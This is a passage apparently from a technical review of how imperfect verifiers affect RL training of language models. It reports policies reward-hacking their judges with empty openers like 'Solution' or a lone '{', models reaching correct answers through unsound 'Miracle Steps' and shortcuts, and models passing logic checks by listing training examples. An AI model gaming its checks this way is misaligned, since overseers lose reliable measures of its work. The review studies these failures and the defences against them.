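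More recent audits have traced many of the programs' errors to their settings. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi summarize, four configurations of common checkers received the same rewritten answers, all provably equal to the reference, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. The audit also found that one program accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

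### What happens when a policy trains against a judge

To recover correct answers that the checking program had wrongly rejected, Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier in which a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecked every answer the program rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with each verifier. Its average score over six mathematics benchmarks reached 55.0 with the program alone and 57.3 with the hybrid, which took about a quarter more training time.

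They then fine-tuned the small judge for the task. Among the responses that the program had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the responses it accepted were correct. But it was a worse source of reward. After about 450 updates, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy worsened. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the judge accepted. The run peaked at a score of 55.6, hardly better than with the program alone, and then collapsed.

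A judge's accuracy on ordinary responses is therefore a poor guide to its reliability in training. In a separate test with planted exploits, the original small judge accepted meaningless symbols 23.6% of the time, although no policy had exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was not capable enough to find the weakness. In a later run with a judge that gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, the judge's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They attribute this to the absence of written reasoning that a response could steer, but a single run is weak evidence for preferring such judges in general.

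Zhao and colleagues found that a model judge could accept empty responses after one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Thought process:" with nothing after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was much larger than the policy and had access to the reference answer. To see how common the weakness was, the team tested ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and "Solution" in four languages, on every question in five test sets. None of these responses contained an answer, so any acceptance was an error.

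| Judge | Accepted on average | Accepted in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier, a model trained for checking | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B, the team's own judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The worst case is the most successful empty response on the test set where it worked best. This case matters more for training than the average because a policy needs only one response that works.

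Removing the question from the judge's prompt greatly reduced errors in mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B's average error rate on grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero, perhaps because a judge that sees the question starts solving it instead of comparing two answers. On general reasoning questions, its error rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts was unreliable. This raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's error rate on grade-school problems from 12.8% to 87.6%.

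Zhao and colleagues trained their own judge on 160,000 existing examples plus 20,000 opening sentences from real solutions, labelled as wrong. It resisted the ten test responses without losing agreement with human graders, but they did not train a policy against it. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026) did include policy training, according to Gupta and Joshi. Fine-tuning judges on tokens that had fooled them prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused. A fresh search then found new tokens that the fine-tuned judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

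DeepSeek-AI had considered a language model a robust verifier when it compares a short answer with a known one. These results suggest that this is true for some models and prompts, and that developers have to test whether it is true for theirs.

### Random errors and repeatable ones

Random false acceptances give a policy nothing to exploit, as the previous section showed, and a verifier can still teach when it also rejects some correct answers at random. Suppose it accepts a random 80% of correct answers and a random 30% of wrong ones, and the policy is right 40% of the time. The verifier then accepts 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50 of all responses. At that rate the standard deviation is also 0.5, so in a large group GRPO gives accepted responses an advantage of +1 and rejected ones −1. On average:

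- a correct answer receives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6;
- a wrong answer receives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4.

Many single updates push the wrong way, but over thousands of them correct answers gain.

Now keep both error rates and let every false acceptance fall on one response. The policy writes "Solution" 18% of the time, and the verifier always accepts it while rejecting all other wrong answers. It still accepts 30% of wrong answers (0.18/0.60). But "Solution" earns +1 every time, compared with +0.6 for a correct answer, so training favours it over solving the problem. The error rate does not stay at 30% either. If "Solution" grew to 48% of responses and other wrong answers shrank to 12%, the verifier would accept 80% of wrong answers, the same as its rate for right ones, and its verdicts would no longer separate right from wrong on average. (How fast an accepted error grows also depends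 on the parameters it shares with correct responses, as the previous section explained.)

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes random verifier errors in general. Let J be the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Under GRPO, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong answers by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. In the example this is 0.5/0.5 = 1, the difference between +0.6 and −0.4. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks toward zero. If J is zero the policy drifts, and if J is negative wrong answers take over. As long as J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result. A verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many updates as a perfect one.

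Gupta and Joshi reproduced the switch at J = 0 in experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems. They also found that slower learning led to lower results when training stopped at a fixed point. Runs at J = 0.3 ended at 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and at 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards.

### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

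*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) makes a larger claim in its title than in its text. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems with three unit tests each and deliberately corrupted the results. In the main series, each time a problem came up, they reversed the results for the whole group of responses with a fixed probability. Up to a probability of 20%, the final reward on 90 held-out problems was within 1 percentage point of clean training, and at 30% it was within about 2. At 20%, the uncertainty is wider than that 1-point margin, since the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

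Reversing the rewards of a whole group is a mild kind of noise. It negates every advantage, so with probability p the update goes in the wrong direction, and the average update is (1 − 2p) times the clean one. At p = 20%, the average update keeps 60% of its size and still goes in the right direction. Errors that affect responses separately change the ranking within a group, and they did more damage. With only 10% of individual responses reversed, the best reward fell from 0.900 to 0.864, and with 10% of test results reversed, it fell to 0.854.

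Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with judge models, whose errors are not redrawn at random. The policy peaked at 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and at 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the policy then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. The researchers call this consistent with overoptimization but do not claim to have identified an exploit. They also say their main experiments cannot show the effects of persistent blind spots.

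Zhu and Kang reached the opposite verdict in *Noisy data is destructive to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (2026) because they studied a different kind of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, their wrong reference answers came from the model's own mistakes, so on those questions the verifier always rewards the error the model is already inclined to make and rejects the right answer. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong in this way and by 9.8 points when all were. Gupta and Joshi conclude from cases like these that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. They also warn that 44 of the 46 training studies they reviewed used a Qwen model. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B learned well with rewards reversed on 40% of questions, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

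Even persistent errors can do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied the gaps in a test suite that is in real use. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so these errors do not average out. In a preregistered analysis, Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python problems, once with the original tests (about three per problem) and once with about a hundred additional ones. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new problems, the model trained with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the difference.

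Of 2,821 accepted programs that failed the additional tests, close to half contained real bugs. The share of these buggy programs was already at its long-run level in the first training steps and did not grow over 400 steps. The untrained model also wrote the same wrong programs. Training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching new ones. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

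### Errors that many questions share

Each of Zhang's false acceptances applied to only one problem, whereas "Solution" was accepted on nearly every question. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated this difference in a system small enough to calculate exactly. A tiny language model learned the 64 products of the digits 2 to 9, with 100 possible two-digit answers. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each product. The researchers kept the number of accepted errors constant and varied how many products shared the same accepted wrong answer.

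Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each question, training reduced this share to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 questions, the share ended at an average of 16% and accuracy at 84%, although the ten runs varied widely. The difference was much larger with GRPO's sampled groups, where the shared wrong answer came to make up most of what the verifier accepted.

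This happens because the model uses the same parameters for all questions. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer, the update makes that answer more likely, and part of the change carries over to the other questions. When the verifier rejects it, the answer scores below the group's average, and the update makes it less likely on every question. Updates from the other 63 questions therefore counteract an error that the verifier accepts on only one question, but not an error that it accepts on all of them. When Li and colleagues gave each question its own copy of the model, the effect disappeared.

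The number of errors a verifier makes can therefore be a poor guide to which ones to fix. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that eliminated the same number of wrongly accepted answers. One fixed an error common to all questions, and the other fixed scattered errors. Fixing the common error raised accuracy by 8 points more than fixing the scattered ones at one learning rate, and by 38 points more at a higher rate. They hypothesize that the distinction between common and scattered errors explains why earlier studies disagree, but nobody has yet measured it in a large language model. It is consistent with the results so far, in which gaps in the tests for a single problem did little damage and empty opening phrases ruined whole runs.

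### Scores that rise without informative rewards

If a checker accepts correct and incorrect answers at the same rate, J is zero and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts no systematic learning. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Rulin Shao and colleagues, describes an apparent exception. Gupta and Joshi report that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

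The gain was largely confined to Qwen models. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with the same training, and even the Qwen gains mostly vanished on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which had newer problems.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. They argue that clipping amplifies habits the model already has. Qwen's habit of reasoning in the style of computer code helps with these problems. A second group suspects that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group found gains in some models outside the Qwen family. It argues that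 the effect of clipping is too small to matter and attributes the result to the strength of the model.

A higher score after training does not show that the verifier supplied useful information. A developer can test this by repeating the run with random rewards, on more than one family of models and with problems published after those models were trained.

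## Correct answers reached by invalid reasoning

The checks in the previous section sometimes marked answers incorrectly. Even a verifier that marks the answer correctly can reward bad reasoning, because a response can reach the correct answer through steps that don't establish it. Such a response is an accepted error only if the intended task is to derive the answer.

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives a short example from a model trained only on final answers. A process reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up 2 units and then reflects it in the y-axis. Six applications take a point S₀ to S₆ = (−7, −1), and the question asks for S₀. The model started by undoing the three moves in reverse order:

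(−7, −1) → (7, −1) → (7, −3) → (7, 3).

This undoes one application, so (7, 3) is S₅. The model counted each move as a whole application and labeled the point S₃. It then undid the three moves again, got (−7, −1) and labeled that S₀, although it had only worked back to S₄. The answer is still correct because two applications return any point to where it started, so S₀ and S₄ are the same point, but the model's reasoning did not include this fact. If both reflections had been in the y-axis, each application would have moved the point up 2 units, and the same method would have given (−7, −5) instead of the correct (−7, −13).

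Even a perfect answer checker gives this response full reward.

### Six ways to be right by accident

The researchers studied Qwen3-4B-Base trained using PPO with an outcome reward. They collected four responses to each of 170 problems from four mathematics benchmarks. Gemini-2.5-Pro generated a first list of failure types, which four annotators with substantial training in mathematics revised after reviewing the responses.

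| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, and it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3 and declares the rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle Steps | After some confused working, suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
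| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which turns out to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

These types differ in seriousness. A student who forgets to rule out x = 0 has nearly solved the problem, but a solution with a Miracle Step is missing the main reasoning the problem required.

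Larger models from 2025 also reached correct answers through unsound reasoning. The researchers picked 32 problems on which all of their small model's correct answers had rested on unsound reasoning, and gave each problem once to four stronger models. Annotators found unsound reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the problems were chosen for being prone to such errors, these rates may not hold for other problems. o4-mini's solutions were also terse, which made them hard to assess.

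Miracle Steps suggest that the model remembers the answer but fails to derive it. To test this, the researchers made the model answer without writing any working and checked its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer in 83% of the Miracle Steps cases, compared with 63% of the other unsound solutions. The difference is consistent with memorization but doesn't prove it, because a model that could work out or guess the answer without writing anything down would also pass the test. The researchers acknowledge that they would need to know the training data to settle the question.

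### Rewarding the solution against a rubric

The researchers then replaced the outcome reward with a single score for the whole solution, so they did not have to combine rewards for individual steps. For each training problem, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a ten-point rubric that any valid method could satisfy. The rubrics required explicit links between steps, so a solution that jumped to the answer lost points. Gemini scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and the researchers trained a second 4-billion-parameter model to reproduce its scores. This rubric reward model supplied the reward in a new training run with the same settings as the first.

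The main measure is Pass@1024, the chance that at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem succeeds. The standard version requires only a correct answer, while the verified version also requires sound reasoning. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the results were:

| | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Pass@1024 | 57.9% | 83.9% |
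| Verified Pass@1024 | 26.7% | 62.6% |

Across the benchmarks, the number of Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113 and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, apparently because the solutions became longer and included more checks. On the reflection problem, for example, the rubric-trained model proved that two applications cancel, correctly concluded that S₀ = S₆, and then made an error in an unnecessary check.

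### Who does the verifying

Gemini-2.5-Pro decides whether a solution counts as verified by reading it alongside the problem and the reference answer and looking for the six kinds of error. Its verdicts matched human labels on 88% of about 860 solutions with correct answers. On individual solutions it errs on the strict side, since it rejected 93 of the 555 that people judged sound but passed only 9 of the 304 that they judged unsound.

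A problem with 1,024 attempts counts as solved if Gemini mistakenly passes even one of them. If Gemini passed 3% of unsound solutions independently of one another, it would have a 78% chance of passing at least one of 50 unsound correct answers to a problem. Its errors are probably not independent, so the real risk may be smaller, but the human check covered four responses per problem from each model, which is too few to determine whether it is.

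Gemini also wrote the rubrics and supplied the scores for the reward model, so training pushed the policy toward solutions that Gemini, its evaluator, rates highly. The researchers checked whether Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model and found little sign of it. Gemini wrongly rejected about 17% of that model's sound solutions and 16% of the outcome-trained model's.

The human labels allow a comparison that doesn't depend on Gemini. Annotators judged 152 of 403 correct answers from the outcome-trained model unsound, and 153 of 457 from the rubric-trained model. The unsound share fell from 38% to 33%, much less than the 71% drop in Miracle Steps would suggest. On this sample, rubric training increased the number of sound solutions but didn't reduce the number of unsound ones. The count of Miracle Steps excludes unsound solutions that received a perfect rubric score from Gemini, on the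 grounds that a rubric reward couldn't have corrected them. This exclusion may make the rubric-trained model look better than it is.

The rubric seems to have improved the reasoning, though the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. The reward model was imperfect, since 17.6% of the correct answers it gave full marks were reached by unsound reasoning. It also stayed fixed during a fairly short run, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model trained for longer would learn to exploit it.

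### Whether the reasoning produces the answer

A model can also write out reasoning when it would have given the same answer without it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this in two ways in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

For causal importance of reasoning (CIR), they cut off the chain of thought after its first k tokens and made the model answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability of the model's original answer after k tokens, and p_T its probability after the full chain of T tokens. Then

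CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If the probability is 95% wherever the cut falls, CIR is zero and the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason. If the probability is 5% for the first four fifths of the chain and 95% after that, CIR is about 0.40 (using natural logarithms).

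To measure sufficiency of reasoning (SR), the researchers deleted the answer from the chain and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, work out an answer twice, once from the question and the reasoning together and once from the reasoning alone. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Vague reasoning scores low because it is of little use without the question.

Neither score measures validity. The faulty solution to the reflection problem could score high on both, because its miscounted steps do lead to the model's answer. Conversely, a flawless derivation of something the model already knew would have a CIR close to zero.

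Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 tasks, mostly puzzles and small algorithmic exercises. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. In a task about rearranging a matrix, the model gave the correct final matrix more often, but its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

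To test whether the reasoning helped, they trained the same model to answer directly. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the direct version scored about 5 points higher on average. Where at least one score was high, the version trained with reasoning scored 18 points higher. Outcome rewards therefore seem to preserve useful reasoning where the task requires it, but they give a small model no incentive to produce it where the model can do the task without it.

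Two remedies worked. On eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first trained the model to imitate 64 worked explanations from a stronger model. SR then reached about 0.65 during reinforcement learning instead of falling below 0.1. The second remedy, adding CIR or SR to the reward, also raised both scores and left accuracy about the same. Because a model could earn the SR reward by restating the question in its reasoning, the researchers measured again with the restatements removed and still found a gain.

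### Whether the solution does the work the problem sets

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what they call solution hacking, in which a model gets the right answer by replacing an essential step with search, guessing or an unsupported assertion. To count as a hack, the shortcut must replace a step that the problem targets and bypass the ability being tested, not merely differ from the reference solution. The remaining reasoning must also fail to establish the answer on its own. Trying candidate roots is legitimate if the search covers every possibility, but recalling one chemical compound and checking it against a single measurement is a hack if other compounds might also fit.

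To provide labels, 21 experts with doctorates judged 300 solutions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with one expert per solution. An automatic judge then combined votes from three language models, none of which voted on its own solutions. The judge agreed with the experts on 75% of the solutions. It flagged as hacks 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% at olympiad level and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. On the harder problems, the share of correct answers it flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

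These figures are not necessarily lower bounds for every model, although the researchers call them that because the judge missed 39% of the hacks the experts found and wrongly flagged only 17% of the clean solutions. If 20% of a model's solutions were hacks, a judge with those error rates would flag about 26%. The error rates may well differ outside the labelled sample, which deliberately included many suspicious solutions. For the three strongest models, though, a correction based on the expert labels raised the estimates from an earlier version of the judge.

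The definition is also harder to apply than it looks. In the paper's main mathematical example, a model has to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, tests nearby numbers for primality and multiplies the candidates until the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves the answer is correct, even though the model may have avoided the intended number theory. The hack rates therefore include some answers that were adequately justified by an unintended method, along with unsupported ones.

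A different experiment gives better evidence that many of the shortcuts led to answers the models couldn't derive. The researchers told three models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. Under the strictest version, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of hacks fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts that the models couldn't replace with a derivation.

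Checking each step for errors would not reliably catch these cases, since a numerical search can be free of mistakes. Ren and colleagues tried a step checker that passed 14.7% of the hacked solutions and flagged 53.0% of the clean ones.

They suggest that reinforcement learning encourages hacking, because a verifier rewards a lucky guess and gives nothing for declining to answer. This is a conjecture that they did not test with a training experiment. Their comparison of model versions gave mixed results. The flagged share fell from 49.5% to 37.0% over successive GPT models. It also fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions of Claude Opus, but rose to 35.2% in the next version.

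### The argument that answer rewards favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards improve reasoning even though no one checks it. Let α be the probability that a response with correct reasoning gives the right answer, and β the same probability for flawed reasoning. Let p_c be the share of responses with correct reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the reward. In a large group, GRPO's average advantages are

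- for correct reasoning, (1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ;
- for flawed reasoning, −p_c(α − β)/σ.

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of correct reasoning rises steadily. The argument has the same form as Rad and colleagues' analysis of random verifier errors, where a false acceptance corresponds to flawed reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer.

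The first premise is that correct reasoning succeeds more often than flawed reasoning. But if the model remembers the answer, flawed reasoning succeeds almost every time, so the gap between their success rates, α − β, is near zero and training exerts almost no pressure toward a sound derivation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this premise can fail when biases from earlier training happen to produce right answers. The second premise is that the groups are large and contain both successes and failures.

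Even when both premises hold, the conclusion may not follow, because a model can choose to try to reason correctly but can't ensure that it succeeds. Take the earlier example of yes-or-no questions, where trying yields a valid derivation 40% of the time and no answer otherwise, and guessing is right half the time. Suppose the model tries on half of its attempts and guesses on the rest. Valid derivations always give the right answer, so α = 1. Flawed responses are right 25 times in 80, so β = 0.31, and the theorem's inequalities hold comfortably. But guessing still earns more reward than trying, so if training can change only how often the model tries, the share of valid derivations will fall toward zero. For that share to grow instead, training must also make trying succeed more often, or guessing must earn less reward.

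How much guessing pays depends on the question. For multiple-choice problems, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write

β = (1 − λ)s + λ/n,

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is the model's tendency to prefer the right option despite flawed reasoning. Pure guessing gives β = 0.5 with two options and 0.1 with ten. Implausible wrong options raise s, because the model can eliminate them without solving anything. When the researchers trained Qwen2-7B on two-option questions, its accuracy on a ten-option test was 39.9% if the wrong option was the least tempting available and 47.0% if it was the most tempting. They measured answers and not the soundness of the reasoning, but the result shows that the chance of guessing right is not the only thing that matters.

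Wen and colleagues also tested their claim on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after outcome training. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning in each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. On the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025, the original model caught up with the trained one when both had many attempts and only the answer had to be correct. When the reasoning had to be correct as well, the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts. The advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third benchmark that included many physics problems.

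In Wen and colleagues' training run, the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. Outcome rewards can therefore improve reasoning and still leave much of it unsound. The improvement is compatible with the Miracle Steps results because Wen and colleagues compared a trained model with its untrained version, whereas the Miracle Steps researchers compared two kinds of training.

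This improvement did not appear in two other studies. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest examples remained poor throughout training, as scored by GPT-5-mini. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), outcome training raised accuracy on questions combining text and images, but the whole gain came from correct answers that the reasoning didn't support, and the share of answers that were both correct and consistent with the reasoning stayed the same.

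### Whether outcomes contain enough information

A theoretical result in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* appears to make step rewards unnecessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, learning from outcomes instead of step rewards increases the data required by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. Their method fits a reward to each step so that the rewards along every recorded attempt add up to its observed outcome. Any algorithm that learns from step rewards can then use these estimates.

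The proof assumes a fixed set of recorded attempts and a family of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. The records must also cover the situations that a better policy would reach. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, each recorded attempt is a series of random choices, and the best policy always takes the first option. If a situation is defined only by the step number, half of the attempts contain the right choice in each situation. But in a language model, the situation is the entire text so far, and only one attempt in 1,024 contains the whole correct sequence. When discussing a related training method, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage condition loses its advantage when each token is a step.

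They left open the case in which the model gathers new attempts as it learns, as in RLVR. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, showed that outcomes can be enough in that case too, under similar conditions. They also constructed a two-step problem where learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards as the number of parameters in the reward function grows.

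The most important premise here is that the outcome reward equals the sum of the true step rewards. If the true step rewards measure validity, the solution to the reflection problem violates this premise, because it earns the full outcome reward despite its miscounted steps. Step rewards fitted to such outcomes would credit the miscounting for the right answer. More outcome data of the same kind would make the estimate of that credit more precise but would not remove it.

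## Reward hacking in logic tasks

In mathematics, a verifier usually compares a response with one reference answer. Many logic tasks have no single reference answer because differently written rules can be equally correct, so the verifier has to test what a response implies. A response can have the right implications without containing any of the reasoning the task asks for.

### A rule and a list that pass the same check

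An inductive task gives labelled examples and asks for a general rule that explains them. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that generates such tasks about trains. It picks a hidden rule, such as "the train has a yellow car", generates random trains and uses the rule to label each one eastbound or westbound. The resulting benchmark, SLR-Bench, has about 19,000 tasks in 20 levels of increasing difficulty. A model is given the labelled trains and has to write a rule in Prolog, a programming language for logic. The prompt prescribes the form of the rule and asks for the shortest correct one. A program then runs the model's rule and checks that it classifies all of the eastbound trains and none of the westbound trains as eastbound.

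Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that some models pass this check without finding a rule. Suppose train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. The intended answer is

eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

This means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and C is red. The shortcut is

eastbound(train0).

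Both answers give the two trains their correct labels, so the program accepts both. But the rule also classifies new trains, whereas the list applies only to train0. The list also breaks the prompt's instructions, but the program doesn't enforce them.

In one task, GPT-5 wrote its list as a rule that a train is eastbound if it contains one of several named cars. Each car belongs to only one train, so the rule is still a list of trains. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal their shortcuts. However, the prompt asks for an answer in exactly this form, so a model that was only following the format would write the same thing.

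### Renaming the trains

To tell rules from lists, Helff and colleagues check each answer twice:

1. The program runs the answer on the original task and checks the labels as usual.
2. The tester gives every train and car a new name. For example, train0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1. Colours, lengths and labels stay the same, and each train keeps its cars.
3. The program runs the same answer, without any changes, on the renamed task.
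4. An answer that passes the original task and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut.

The red-car rule still works in the renamed task because it doesn't mention any particular train or car. Prolog substitutes t1 for T and c1 for C, finds that c1 is red and concludes that t1 is eastbound. The derivation is the same except for the names. The list fails because it implies only that train0 is eastbound, and the renamed task has t1 instead of train0.

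Moya and colleagues showed that it is impossible to tell from a verifier's decisions alone which accepted responses are wrong. The renaming test works because it adds a fact about the task, namely that a correct rule cannot depend on arbitrary names. The test needs no human judge and no access to the model's reasoning.

The test misses other ways of avoiding the rule. A model could list the eastbound trains by describing each one's full combination of colours and lengths and joining the descriptions with "or". This list would still pass after renaming, and so would a rule that fits the given trains by coincidence. The number of shortcuts detected is therefore a lower bound on the number of accepted answers that fail to capture the hidden rule. Checking answers on new trains would catch many of the rest, and the generator could supply those trains because it has the rule.

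### Which models used shortcuts

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks, 50 from each level. The table shows some of the results. OpenAI doesn't publish full details of its training, so the entries for its models are presumptions.

| Model | Trained with RLVR | Real rules, levels 16–20 | Shortcuts, levels 16–20 (of 250) | Shortcuts, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumably | 50% | 1 | 4 |
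| GPT-5-mini, high effort | presumably | 44% | 59 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | presumably | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | presumably | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | presumably | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | no | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | presumably not | 1% | 0 | 0 |

None of the eight models without RLVR produced a shortcut. Across all models, 40 shortcuts occurred in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-nano produced most of these, but shortcuts also increased with difficulty among the other models, from about 4 in the easier levels to 128 in the harder ones.

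Shortcuts can also reverse the ranking of two models. On the five hardest levels, GPT-5-nano would have scored about 77% and GPT-5 about 50% if only labels were checked, but GPT-5-nano found a real rule in only 3% of those tasks.

GPT-5-mini used more shortcuts when it had more computation for reasoning, with 0 at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation goes into finding and exploiting shortcuts. Most of the improvement was still genuine, since the number of real rules the model found rose from about 550 at low effort to about 800 at high. Shortcuts made up none of its roughly 450 failures at low effort, but about two in five of its 205 failures at high effort.

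### Whether training causes the shortcuts

The comparison between models can't establish that RLVR causes shortcuts, because the models come from different developers and differ in size, training data and the length of their reasoning. Two RLVR-trained models, OLMo-3 7B and 32B, produced no shortcuts, and GPT-5-mini produced none at low effort, so RLVR doesn't always lead to shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had the same training as OLMo-3 32B but more of it, produced 13 shortcuts. This closer comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one pair of models and a small number of cases.

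Helff and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. They rewarded one copy using the ordinary label check and the other using the check on renamed tasks. They scored both copies with both checks, on a scale up to 10.

With the label check, the label score and the score on renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. The label score then kept rising while the score on renamed tasks levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. With the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

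Only the verifier differed, so this experiment is much better evidence of cause than the comparison between models. It shows that training with a label check can lead a model to use shortcuts and that a stricter check can prevent this. It doesn't show that GPT-5-nano learned its shortcuts from a similar verifier, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what tasks and checks it was trained on. The experiment also had just one run per verifier, on one small model and one kind of puzzle.

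It also doesn't show that training created the shortcut. Li and colleagues argue that RLVR mostly makes accepted responses more common without changing the proportions of right and wrong ones among them, and that hacks therefore come from the original model. The two scores began close together, so lists must have been rare at first, but the original model may have written one occasionally. Their work also suggests why listing could spread. Training tends to amplify errors that many questions share, and listing passes the label check on every task, even though the names in the lists differ.

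Difficulty probably matters too, because a list that is the only accepted response to a hard task receives the largest advantage GRPO can give.

### When an unproved claim pays

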